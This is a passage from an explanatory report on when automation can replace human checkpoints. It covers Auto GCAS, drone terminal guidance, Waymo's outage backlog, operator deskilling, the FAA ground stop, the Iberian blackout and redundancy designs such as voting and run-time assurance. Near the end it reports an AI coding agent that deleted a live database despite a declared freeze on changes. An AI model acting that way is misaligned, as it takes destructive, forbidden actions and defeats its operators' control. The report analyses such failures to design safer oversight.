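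The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. If so, it would prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, but this is the developer's own estimate. Some of the rescued pilots might also have recovered without it. The first one helped the autopilot by pulling 7 g, and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the autopilot alone would have. Still, because the system acts only at the last instant, it is unlikely to make many unnecessary rescues.

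Auto GCAS is limited mainly by its data. It relies on GPS and a terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, and a navigation fault that affects the system can also confuse the pilot. In December 2023, an F-16's combined GPS and inertial unit failed in cloud off South Korea, according to The Aviationist's *Embedded GPS/INS Failure and Pilot Disorientation Led to 2023 F-16C Mishap* (2024). The pilot lost the main attitude display, became disoriented while relying on an inaccurate backup, and ejected at 1,730 feet. A safeguard that needed data from the same unit would have failed when the pilot was most likely to need it. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) on a fatal F-16 crash in Michigan lists degraded GPS and the pilot's fixation as contributing factors.

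The navigation data are therefore a new single point of failure for the protection, but not for the flight. If they fail, the pilot is no worse off than without Auto GCAS, except perhaps for trusting it too much. An unnecessary 5-g pull would be more dangerous, for example in close formation. But Auto GCAS makes one brief recovery that the pilot can cancel, whereas the original MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

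Letting a human intervene can itself add risk. In earlier flight tests of automatic ground avoidance, pilots who pushed the controls the wrong way for 0.3 seconds lost hundreds of extra feet of altitude. The testers decided to lock pilots out of roll and yaw during the recovery, while still letting them pull up harder or switch the system off.

The US Navy will also install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Naval Aviation News (2026) describes a similar safeguard for the Marine Corps's older Hornets.

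Garmin's Autoland lands a light aircraft when the pilot stops responding. It made its first emergency landing near Denver in December 2025, after a plane lost cabin pressure and controllers could not reach the two pilots. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* quotes the plane's owner, who said the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned, which would mean they were serving as its backup.

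Automation can also contribute to the kind of crash Auto GCAS prevents. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a US safety committee's warning that pilots who rely too much on autopilot and lose their hand-flying skills can fly into the ground. Auto GCAS should erode those skills less, because it flies the aircraft only in an emergency.

### Reactor trips and grid relays

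Some safety functions have to be automatic because people are too slow to perform them. When certain readings in a nuclear reactor cross a set limit, the protection system inserts control rods and stops the chain reaction without waiting for an operator. On a power line, a protective relay detects the surge of current from a short circuit and signals a breaker to disconnect the line within a fraction of a second. If an operator had to approve the disconnection, the equipment would begin to burn before they could respond.

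These systems didn't remove a human checkpoint, so they aren't evidence of what happens when one is removed. They do show why some decisions suit a machine. The relay compares a few measurements with its settings, and engineers can test it by feeding it artificial currents.

Both systems do only part of the job. Stopping a reactor's chain reaction is a good first response to many faults, but the fuel keeps producing heat and must still be cooled. At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut down automatically, and the operators then had to manage the cooling with a misleading instrument.

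Relays can also take the wrong action. In November 1965 a relay in Ontario disconnected a line that was carrying more power than the relay's setting allowed. The power shifted to other lines, which also disconnected, and much of the northeastern United States went dark. The relay worked as set, so the weak point was the setting, which people had chosen years earlier and not updated. Once the lines began to disconnect, no operator could have reviewed each disconnection in time.

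### Drones that lose contact with their pilots

In Ukraine, soldiers use small first-person-view (FPV) drones to carry explosives into vehicles and trenches. The pilot steers by watching video from the drone, so an attack needs both a skilled pilot and a working radio link. A jammer breaks the link by drowning out the pilot's commands with strong radio signals on the same frequencies.

Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. A drone attacking that equipment therefore loses contact with its pilot on the final approach, when steering matters most. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes interfere with its drones. Even a working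 link can lag by two or three seconds, while a truck going 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

Onboard terminal guidance removes the need for the link to the pilot at the end of the flight. The pilot flies the drone towards the target, finds it in the video and locks on. A small computer on the drone then tracks the target's image and steers towards it. One Ukrainian system, ZIR, can lock on from a kilometre away, well outside a 300-metre jamming zone. The pilot still chooses the target and decides to attack, but no longer steers the last stretch.

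CSIS reports that such guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figures come from interviews rather than a trial, though CSIS writes that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct. Some of those companies may sell drones or guidance systems, and missions with and without the guidance may have differed in their targets, weather or jamming.

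CSIS says guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but the figure calculated from its success rates is between 3.5 and 8 times. Those rates better match its other estimate, that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. At a 12% success rate, a unit needs about eight drones on average to get one hit, and at 75% it needs one or two.

Pilot skill matters as well as the link. Operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed 10–15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. If both groups face similar jamming, skill alone multiplies the success rate by two to five. Guidance therefore seems to compensate for inexperience as well as lost signals, and soldiers can learn to use it in less than a day.

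The technology is spreading, but newer evidence doesn't seem to include a better measurement of its success. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) examines Russia's work on military AI. Both sides also fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre instead of by radio. Jamming can't break that link, so the pilot can keep steering to the end, though the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. A jam-proof link is therefore an alternative to removing the pilot from the last stretch of the flight.

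With terminal guidance, the attack depends on a vision model and the data it was trained on. Decoys and camouflage can fool such models, and CSIS reports that developers have to keep retraining target-recognition software as the enemy adapts. A model trained mainly on tanks in summer might fail on tanks under snow. Ukrainian companies sell guidance modules that fit many kinds of drone, so one flaw could affect thousands of them.

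This could be a serious single point of failure if an army came to depend on one module. The risk was still limited in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, compared with nearly two million drones built that year. If the guidance fails, pilots can also steer by hand when the link works, at least outside the jamming zone.

The success rates also don't count mistaken strikes. If a civilian car stops beside the target after lock-on and the link is dead, nobody can call off the strike. A pilot can't steer a jammed manual drone away either, but that drone is less likely to reach the car. So terminal guidance makes both the intended strike and some mistaken ones more likely.

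### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers lost power at one point.

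Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, which is what a human driver should do. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm its choice, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains how this caused trouble:

1. The power cut put out many traffic lights at about the same time.
2. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but many asked for confirmation.
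3. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, creating a backlog.
4. Some cars waited for a reply, adding to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed.
5. As the outage continued, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Waymo hasn't published how many cars asked for help or how long they waited, but a modest increase in requests can cause a backlog even if staff make no mistakes. Suppose staff can answer 30 requests a minute and normally receive 25. If a power cut raises this to 40, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After twenty minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait almost seven minutes for a reply.

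Waymo had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was smaller, and says they worked in smaller outages. Each request would have looked harmless by itself. The weakness arose when a shared cause made many cars send requests at once, so ordinary days were a poor guide to how many staff were needed.

After the outage, Waymo began giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders. The software change should reduce the need for confirmation from remote staff, but Waymo does not say that it removed those staff.

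Whether this makes the cars safer depends partly on which errors the staff were catching. If they almost always confirmed the car's choice, the checkpoint mostly added delay. But police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, where treating a dark traffic light as a four-way stop would have been wrong. Waymo has not published how often staff corrected a car.

The change moves some of the risk to the driving software and the outage information. A false report of a power cut could be serious if it went to every car, because they might all cross junctions too readily, though each car can still use its own sensors to look for traffic. It would help if the software used outage information as a reason to expect dark lights, but not as proof that a particular light is out.

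Sending the information over a mobile network creates another dependency. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire. A car that loses its connection can't reach staff or receive an update, so it has to decide using only what it already has on board.

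Better decisions by individual cars won't fix every jam. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. A person or program has to decide which car moves first, and remote assistance that treats each car separately may struggle to do so. Waymo might therefore reduce its human approvals and still need people to coordinate the fleet.

### When removing the person helps

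These examples fit the comparison of wrong and missed actions in the first section. Removing a checkpoint reduces total harm when:

Right actions × share the person blocks or delays too long × harm of each > Wrong actions × share the person stops × harm of each

An unconscious pilot whose approval is required blocks every recovery and stops no wrong action, so automatic recovery is better regardless of how the harm of a blocked recovery compares with that of a wrong action. For Waymo, a checkpoint that is worth keeping on most days can become harmful within an hour. Confirmation takes a few seconds on an ordinary day, but during a power cut it can block a street, while the share of errors that staff catch stays the same or falls as they hurry.

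When jamming cuts a drone's link to its pilot, letting the drone strike without the pilot has a large benefit, at least for the army that launched it. Estimating how many mistakes the pilot would have prevented requires knowing how often pilots call off a wrong strike in the last few seconds, and nobody seems to have published that.

| Function | Why a person falls short | New or continuing dependence | If it fails |
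|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Unconscious or disoriented | Navigation data, terrain map | The pilot loses the extra protection |
| Reactor trip | Too slow | Sensors and limits | Needless shutdown, or none when needed |
| Grid relay | Too slow | Its settings | Damaged equipment, or a spreading blackout |
| Drone guidance | Jammed link, slow video, low skill | Vision model and training data | Many drones miss, or hit the wrong object |
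| Waymo at dark lights | Too many requests | Driving software, outage information | Many cars stop or cross wrongly |

Removing the human checkpoint helps most when the task is narrow, because a narrow task is easier to test. Auto GCAS has one manoeuvre, and engineers could repeat it 1,670 times. A drone's vision model faces an enemy who tries to create conditions that the model's developers haven't tested, so good results one month may not hold the next.

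A shared flaw also matters more when one event puts the whole fleet in the same situation. If Auto GCAS had a rare fault that affected every F-16, pilots would still usually need the system one at a time, and the Air Force could ground the fleet after the first crash. But a power cut affects hundreds of robotaxis in the same hour, before Waymo has time to correct them.

The system also needs a clear safe action. Pulling up is nearly always safer than hitting the ground, but a robotaxi that stops can block an ambulance. Without a clear safe action, a slow human response isn't enough to justify automation. In 2003, the Patriot crews had too little time to investigate. Firing automatically was no safer, because it protected the battery if the target was a missile but killed friendly airmen if it was their aircraft.

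## Taking over when the automation fails

After Auto GCAS rescues a fighter pilot, the pilot goes back to flying the aircraft. Many other automated systems reverse these roles, with the machine doing the routine work and a person taking over when it fails. Engineers ended AWS's October 2025 outage by manually restoring the address records that the software had emptied.

Recovering from a failure is a separate job from routine work, but organisations seldom have staff just for it. The people who can do it are usually employed for a routine task, such as approving payments or balancing a power grid. When software takes over that task, the organisation may let them go without noticing that it is also losing the people who could step in when the software fails. If it keeps a few of them to watch the software, they can still get out of practice.

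### Why rare takeovers are harder

The classic account of this problem comes from Bainbridge (1983), a British psychologist whose paper *Ironies of Automation* deals mainly with industrial control rooms. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest.
2. The operator mostly watches the machine, and has to take over or call someone more experienced when it goes wrong.
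3. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and knowledge to diagnose the fault.
4. Both fade without use, so an operator who was once experienced may no longer be.
5. The machine hands over when something is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than ordinary running required.

An experienced operator can bring a tank smoothly to a new temperature, but someone out of practice may correct too strongly or too late, making the temperature swing above and below the target. People also can't switch instantly from monitoring a process to controlling it, as Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out.

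The argument can be put as a product:

Unrecovered failures = takeovers needed × share that the person gets wrong

In an invented example, a plant's operators have to take over 20 times a year and fail one time in 100, so the plant has an unrecovered failure every five years on average. Better software then reduces the takeovers to two a year. If the operators now fail one time in ten, because they get less practice and only the hardest faults still reach them, the plant has as many unrecovered failures as before. If they fail one time in 20, it has half as many. Better automation can still make the plant safer, but unrecovered failures fall by a smaller proportion than takeovers do. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

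Early automated plants had an advantage because their operators had once done the work by hand. Colyer (2020), in *Ironies of automation*, notes that many of today's systems were automatic from the start. Their operators may never have learned the manual skills, so refresher training would not be enough.

Training people to follow a fixed procedure has limits too. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, treats variability in human behaviour as indispensable. A person who does a task slightly differently each time is a nuisance in routine work, but may be able to improvise when a fault has no written procedure.

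### What happens to unused skills

Airline pilots provided much of the early evidence. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 of them fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. If this holds more widely, practice at the controls alone won't prepare someone to take over, because the harder part is working out what has happened.

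In medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured whether doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They compared the adenoma detection rate in examinations done without the software before and after its introduction. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

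| | Three months before AI | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The experienced doctors' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). The drop matters for patients because higher detection rates reduce later cancers and deaths, according to evidence cited in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial.

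The Polish study can't show that AI caused the drop, because the examinations weren't randomly assigned and the patients may have differed between the two periods. Season or other changes over time could also explain part of the drop. The confidence interval is about as wide as it would be if all 1,443 examinations were independent, but only 19 doctors performed them, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

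Even if AI was responsible, three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software to point things out. They might break that habit within days, but they would need retraining to recover a lost skill. It's impossible to tell from the detection rates alone which happened.

Learning with AI may also have the opposite effect. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who learned with such software later did better on quality measures than conventionally trained colleagues. This evidence is even weaker, because the study was a retrospective review of only six doctors' records.

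Whether a loss of skill outweighs the benefit of automation depends on how often people have to work without the software. Suppose the software adds 4 percentage points to the detection rate when it is on, and past reliance on it takes away 6 when it is off. Patients as a group benefit as long as it is on for more than 60% of examinations, which a hospital could easily achieve. But if a failure switched the software off everywhere for a month, every doctor would need the unaided skill at once.

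### The air traffic failure of 13 November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped departures across the United States from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time because controllers' radio and radar links had become unreliable. The FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a switch from copper lines to optical fibre.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress his account of the installation on 1 December, which Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) and FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* both report. Combined with the FAA's update of 15 November, it gives this sequence:

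1. On 21 October, a technician tried to install the router, failed and suspended the work.
2. On 13 November, he tried again. He didn't know that the primary fibre line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly.
3. He forced the installation through. This set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line.
4. The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second, which overwhelmed older equipment.
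5. Communications and radar data became unstable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that handle high-altitude traffic, and at several facilities that guide aircraft near airports.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026), controllers reported intermittent signals that at times affected both their primary and backup lines. Their weak point was the shared network, and a flood from one remote site could reach centres across the country.

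Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, or about 4,000 according to the news report *‘I don’t know what to do’* (2026). All of them landed safely. One was flown by a student pilot on his first solo cross-country flight, and a controller in Texas talked him back to his airfield.

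Stopping departures steadily reduced the number of aircraft controllers had to handle. The FAA could leave aircraft on the ground because they were safe there. Those already flying had no equivalent safe state, and people had to guide them down with whatever equipment still worked.

Controllers still had enough working equipment to land aircraft. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds stayed up throughout, though conditions varied. AviationPros' *FAA Issues Nationwide Ground Stop* quotes a controller at the Chicago centre who said it had lost all frequencies and the automation for handing aircraft over to other controllers. Chokshi's *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights* lists other ways to reach a pilot, such as text messages, satellite links and coloured lights from a tower. The landings therefore show what controllers can do with degraded equipment,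 but are much weaker evidence of what they could do after a complete loss of radar and radio.

The weakness was in the network the controllers relied on, and their presence neither created nor removed it. Since nobody had removed the controllers, the case isn't an example of a removed checkpoint creating a single point of failure. A person also set off the flood by forcing a change whose consequences he couldn't see. Days earlier, the FAA had begun introducing an AI tool for managing air traffic. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reports that the tool's maker denied any connection, and the later explanations don't involve it.

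The controllers were also in practice, unlike Bainbridge's operator. They had been keeping aircraft apart all afternoon when the network failed, and they went on doing the same job with worse tools. If software had done that job for the previous five years, the same number of people might have coped far less well.

Protecting the aircraft severely disrupted passengers' travel. Travel Noire, citing Reuters, reports more than 18,000 cancellations over three days and over 1.5 million people affected, though the ground stop did not cause every cancellation.

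### What the FAA and its suppliers dispute

Everyone involved accepts that the network was flooded after the work in Arkansas. They disagree about why the new equipment could do this.

| Party | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Bryan Bedford, FAA | A bad installation and configuration, which exposed a flaw in the network's design |
| Sean Duffy, Transportation Secretary | L3Harris configured the router wrongly and monitored the network inadequately |
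| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made this worse |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), maker of the new device | The device isn't a router and worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it |

The parties' explanations overlap more than their tone suggests. A device can follow its settings and still send messages that older equipment can't handle. HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, said that someone had enabled multicasting, a feature the job didn't need (Burke, 2026, *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*). Whether that setting was careless or reasonable depends on what L3Harris's tests could have revealed beforehand.

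L3Harris says it has asked the router's manufacturer to change its software, but it named neither the manufacturer nor the two types of router, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. HPE says it isn't the manufacturer. Cisco, which made the older routers that the FAA was replacing, has refused to comment, according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*.

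A second site's role is also unclear. In its November update, the FAA named a radar facility in Amarillo, Texas, as another possible source of the traffic, and L3Harris blocked both sites. But the government has said that 68 similar HPE devices caused no problems, and Bedford's account of the failed installation covered only El Dorado.

Duffy told the Senate on 2 December that L3Harris had failed to hand over network logs. L3Harris replied that FAA officials had been able to access them since 14 November. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Duffy's department has asked its inspector general to investigate the contractor's testing, installation and monitoring. The FAA's root-cause analysis is preliminary until that investigation is finished. Every party has a reason to prefer its own version, because the companies have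 contracts and reputations to protect and the government is asking Congress for about $50 billion to replace the old network.

Duffy also admitted that the FAA had not supervised L3Harris closely enough. A second person might have stopped the installation, but probably only if they had separate information about the fibre fault. The failed attempt three weeks earlier was at least a reason for doubt, and nothing reported so far suggests the work was too urgent to wait for an explanation.

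### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in a collapse that no operator could have stopped once it began. According to an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European electricity transmission operators, the first major loss of generation came at 12:32:57, and both countries' grids had collapsed within 27 seconds.

The voltage on the grid had risen too high, and power plants disconnected automatically to protect themselves. Some of those plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. Automatic systems began cutting off customers to match the shrinking supply, but this didn't save the grid. The panel's final report lists several interacting causes, including gaps in voltage control, so the blackout had no single point of failure in the strict sense.

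In the half-hour before the blackout, the grid's power flows and voltages started to oscillate. Operators responded with steps that calmed the oscillations but also tended to raise the voltage. This does not mean they caused the blackout. The added voltage mattered because of the weaknesses in voltage control.

Restoring power took until after midnight in Portugal and about 4 a.m. in Spain. Most power plants need electricity from the grid to start, so operators had to begin with the neighbouring grids of France and Morocco and a few plants that can start on their own. They then reconnected lines, plants and customers in small steps, because connecting too many customers at once can make a weak grid collapse, and a line carrying almost no power can raise the voltage too far.

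Much of this equipment is automatic, but people had to decide what to connect next, find out what was damaged or unavailable, and coordinate several companies by telephone. A country may go decades without needing to do this. Grid operators therefore face Bainbridge's problem in an extreme form, and must get nearly all their practice from drills and simulators.

People had time to use their judgment during the restoration, but not during the 27-second collapse. A grid company that evaluated its control room only on the collapse might wrongly conclude that it didn't need one.

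### One pilot at the controls

Large airliners fly with two pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on two ways of having fewer pilots at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations, as EASA defines them, two pilots are aboard, but one can fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. Single-pilot operations would need only one pilot for the whole flight. Either arrangement would have to be at least as safe as current two-pilot operations.

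The Dutch and German aerospace research centres carried out the work. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) evaluated simulator experiments on workload, awareness and decision-making in normal flight and when something failed. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) separately assessed the risks of both concepts.

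Today's cockpits can't adequately replace several things the second pilot does. According to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the unsolved risks of flying with one pilot included incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking. Only cross-checking resembles an ordinary human checkpoint. In the other cases, the second pilot is a fallback for the first, much as the controllers were for their network.

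Falling asleep may be a bigger problem than sudden illness because it happens more often. In an invented example, a fault that needs an alert pilot occurs once in 10,000 flight hours. Once in a million hours, a lone pilot falls ill, leaving the controls unattended for ten minutes until the resting colleague arrives. A fault would begin during one of these ten-minute gaps about once in 60 billion hours. If a lone pilot dozes for ten minutes once in every 100 hours, a fault would begin during a doze about once in 6 million hours, which is 10,000 times as often.

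An awake second pilot would close this gap. If both pilots sometimes dozed, but independently, a fault would occur while both were asleep only once in 3.6 billion hours. But two people on the same night flight are likely to be tired at the same time, so the real benefit would be smaller. An alarm would also wake most sleepers, though someone who has just woken is poorly prepared to diagnose a fault.

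EASA concluded in its report that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, as quoted in AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). This is weaker than a finding that single-pilot flight is dangerous, so AFM.aero's headline that EASA has ruled it out goes too far. Equivalence is very hard to prove because airline accidents are so rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a new arrangement has fewer than one fatal accident per 10 million flight hours would take about 30 million hours without one. Simulator studies can reveal problems, but they can't supply that much experience.

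The pilots' international federation, IFALPA, agrees with EASA's conclusion and goes further, arguing that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without reducing safety. IFALPA represents people whose jobs are at stake, but its list of risks largely matches EASA's. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) reported in July that Airbus was expected to continue its research and development. That suggests Airbus still sees a future for the idea, but it doesn't address those risks.

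EASA paused its efforts to authorise such flights in mid-2025, and AIN reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before recommending them. The obvious candidates are systems that detect when a pilot is drowsy or ill and cockpits that handle more failures themselves. A monitoring system could alert the resting pilot to return, which would shorten the ten-minute gap. A more capable cockpit would leave fewer failures to the pilot, but they would be the ones its designers couldn't automate a response to, and the pilot would have to handle them after being alone with very little to do.

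## Redundancy and resilience designs that can replace a checkpoint

EASA wants new technology before it lets one pilot do the work of two. Engineers in other fields already have substitutes for a human checkpoint, some of them decades old, but each does only part of what the person did. For example, a voting circuit can reject a false reading, but it can't be held accountable for a decision or restart a power station. The table sorts the main designs by the part of the checkpoint's job they replace.

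| Job | Design | Where a rule calls for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Two-out-of-three voting | Reactor protection, indirectly | Shared faults, faulty voter |
| | Diverse channels | Reactor protection, where practical | An overlooked common weakness |
| | Protection separate from control | Chemical plants, under IEC 61511 | Shared sensor or network |
| | Simple controller that overrides a learned one | No general requirement | Wrong limits, bad sensor data |
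| Imposing delay | Limits on rate and size | US stockbrokers | Many accounts, each under its limit |
| | Staged release and rollback | Mostly company policy | Rare faults, irreversible effects |
| | Trading halts | US stock exchanges | Traders rush to sell before the halt |
| Holding authority | Narrow permissions | Mostly company policy | Permissions wider than anyone realised |
| | Physical interlocks | Dangerous factory machinery | Someone removes or bypasses them |
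| | Two-person rule | US nuclear weapons | Each person relies on the other |
| Recovering | Safe default state | Reactor protection | No state is safe |
| | Running without the control system | Recommended for AI in industry | Nobody has tested it under load |
| | Practised manual mode | Airline pilots, reactor operators | Skills fade, too few staff |

### Catching errors: voting and diverse channels

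In two-out-of-three voting, three channels measure the same thing and the system acts when at least two call for it. If each channel fails with probability p, independently of the others, the vote fails when two or three of them do:

P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.01, this is about 0.0003. Two channels can do better than that against missed actions or against wrong actions, but not against both. Suppose each channel misses 1% of real emergencies and raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet periods:

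| Arrangement | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two channels, either can act | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| Two channels, both must agree | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three channels, any two must agree | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 3,400 |

A machine with a human approver belongs in the third row, because both must agree before anything happens. Adding a third channel and letting any two decide prevents either a sleeping approver or a faulty machine from blocking the right action alone.

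Shared faults take away much of the benefit. If 10% of each channel's failures have a common cause, the beta-factor model puts the vote's failure rate at about 0.0012, four times the rate with independent channels. The voter, which counts the votes, is also in series with everything else. If it fails one time in a thousand, it adds 0.001 to the failure rate, more than three independent channels contribute together. Designers therefore keep voters very simple or build several, each controlling its own valve or breaker.

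Voting is harder to apply to AI. Ghanem cites a test by Nogueira and colleagues of AI-written programs on 224 problems, in which a majority vote of five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Voting also requires outputs that can be compared, as thermometer readings can. Three AI agents planning a delivery route may produce three different plans that are all acceptable.

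Diverse channels reduce shared faults. On 25 February 1983, the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey sent an automatic signal to shut down its reactor, and both breakers that should have opened stayed closed. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. The breakers had also failed three days earlier, but nobody noticed because an operator had used the manual switch at almost the same moment.

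The two breakers were identical, and the same part was poorly maintained in both. The manual switch also triggered a different release mechanism, which the automatic signal did not use. This diversity therefore depended on a person until the US nuclear regulator had plants of this type connect the automatic signal to that mechanism as well.

### Catching errors: separate protection and run-time assurance

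IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in chemical plants and similar industries, separates protection from control. One system might hold a tank at 80 degrees, while another, with its own sensor, logic and valve, cuts off the heat at 120. A plant can combine them only if it builds the control system to safety standards. A plant can credit an ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, the same as the 0.1 credit for an operator.

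Under this arrangement, an AI model could run the tank without a human approving its settings. The protection system would still cut off the heat at 120 degrees, whatever temperature the model set. But it would not save a batch that is ruined at 95 degrees, because it was not designed to protect the product.

Physically separate systems can still share a network. In 2017, attackers put malicious software on the supposedly independent safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Each controller had three processors that checked one another. Luckily, the attackers' software contained a mistake, and the plant shut down when the processors' programs no longer matched.

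Run-time assurance applies a similar separation inside a single machine. Lui Sha, an American computer scientist, developed an early version called the Simplex architecture. It works in four steps:

1. A complex controller, which may be a learned model, proposes an action.
2. A monitor calculates whether a simple backup controller could still keep the machine safe afterwards.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead.
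4. If not, the backup takes over until the machine is well within its limits.

For a warehouse vehicle, the monitor needs only the stopping distance:

Distance needed = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes work and a is the deceleration. At 4 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 5.2 metres to stop. The monitor brakes when an obstacle gets that close, regardless of why the learned controller kept driving. Engineers can verify this calculation even if they can't verify the learned controller. Auto GCAS has the same structure, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller.

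The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions hold. On a wet floor that halves the deceleration, the vehicle needs 9.2 metres to stop, so a monitor set for a dry floor would brake too late. Many tasks also lack a measurable boundary. A program can check that a payment is below $10,000, but it can't determine from the amount alone whether the company owes the money. Ghanem makes the general point that fixed rules and mathematical proofs don't share a language model's blind spots, but they cover only the properties that somebody wrote down.

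### Imposing delay

If a checkpoint's main use was to slow things down, a counter or a timer can replace it. Since 2011, the SEC has required brokers with direct access to US exchanges to automatically block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The rule applied to Knight Capital in 2012, but the firm's $2 million account limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order.

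Limits on individual accounts can also fail to prevent harm that many accounts cause together. If a company allows each AI agent ten deletions an hour and runs 500 agents, they can delete 5,000 files an hour without any agent exceeding its limit. A limit on the total would prevent this, but one runaway agent could then use up the allowance for all of them.

Staged release sends a change to a few machines first and widens it if nothing goes wrong. If a fault shows up on a fraction f of machines, the chance of seeing it on at least one of n trial machines is:

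P(fault appears) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A fault that affects every machine appears immediately in a trial. A fault that affects one machine in a thousand has about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 100 machines, and the trial would need about 3,000 machines to raise that chance to 95%. A fault that depends on a date or a holiday rush may not appear however large the trial is.

A sandbox, a copy of the system cut off from customers, lets developers test an agent before it goes live. Deoras of AWS told Fortune (2026) that without one, an agent will either be too cautious or take actions that are very risky in the long term. He also wants to avoid overwhelming users with requests for correction. But an agent that behaves well in the sandbox may still meet live conditions that nobody thought to copy.

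Automatic rollback returns a system to its last working version when errors rise. It protects well against damage inside the system, but it can't recall an email or a bank transfer. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite a declared freeze on changes. The platform recovered the data from a snapshot, and the platform's owner then separated development from live data, improved rollback and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

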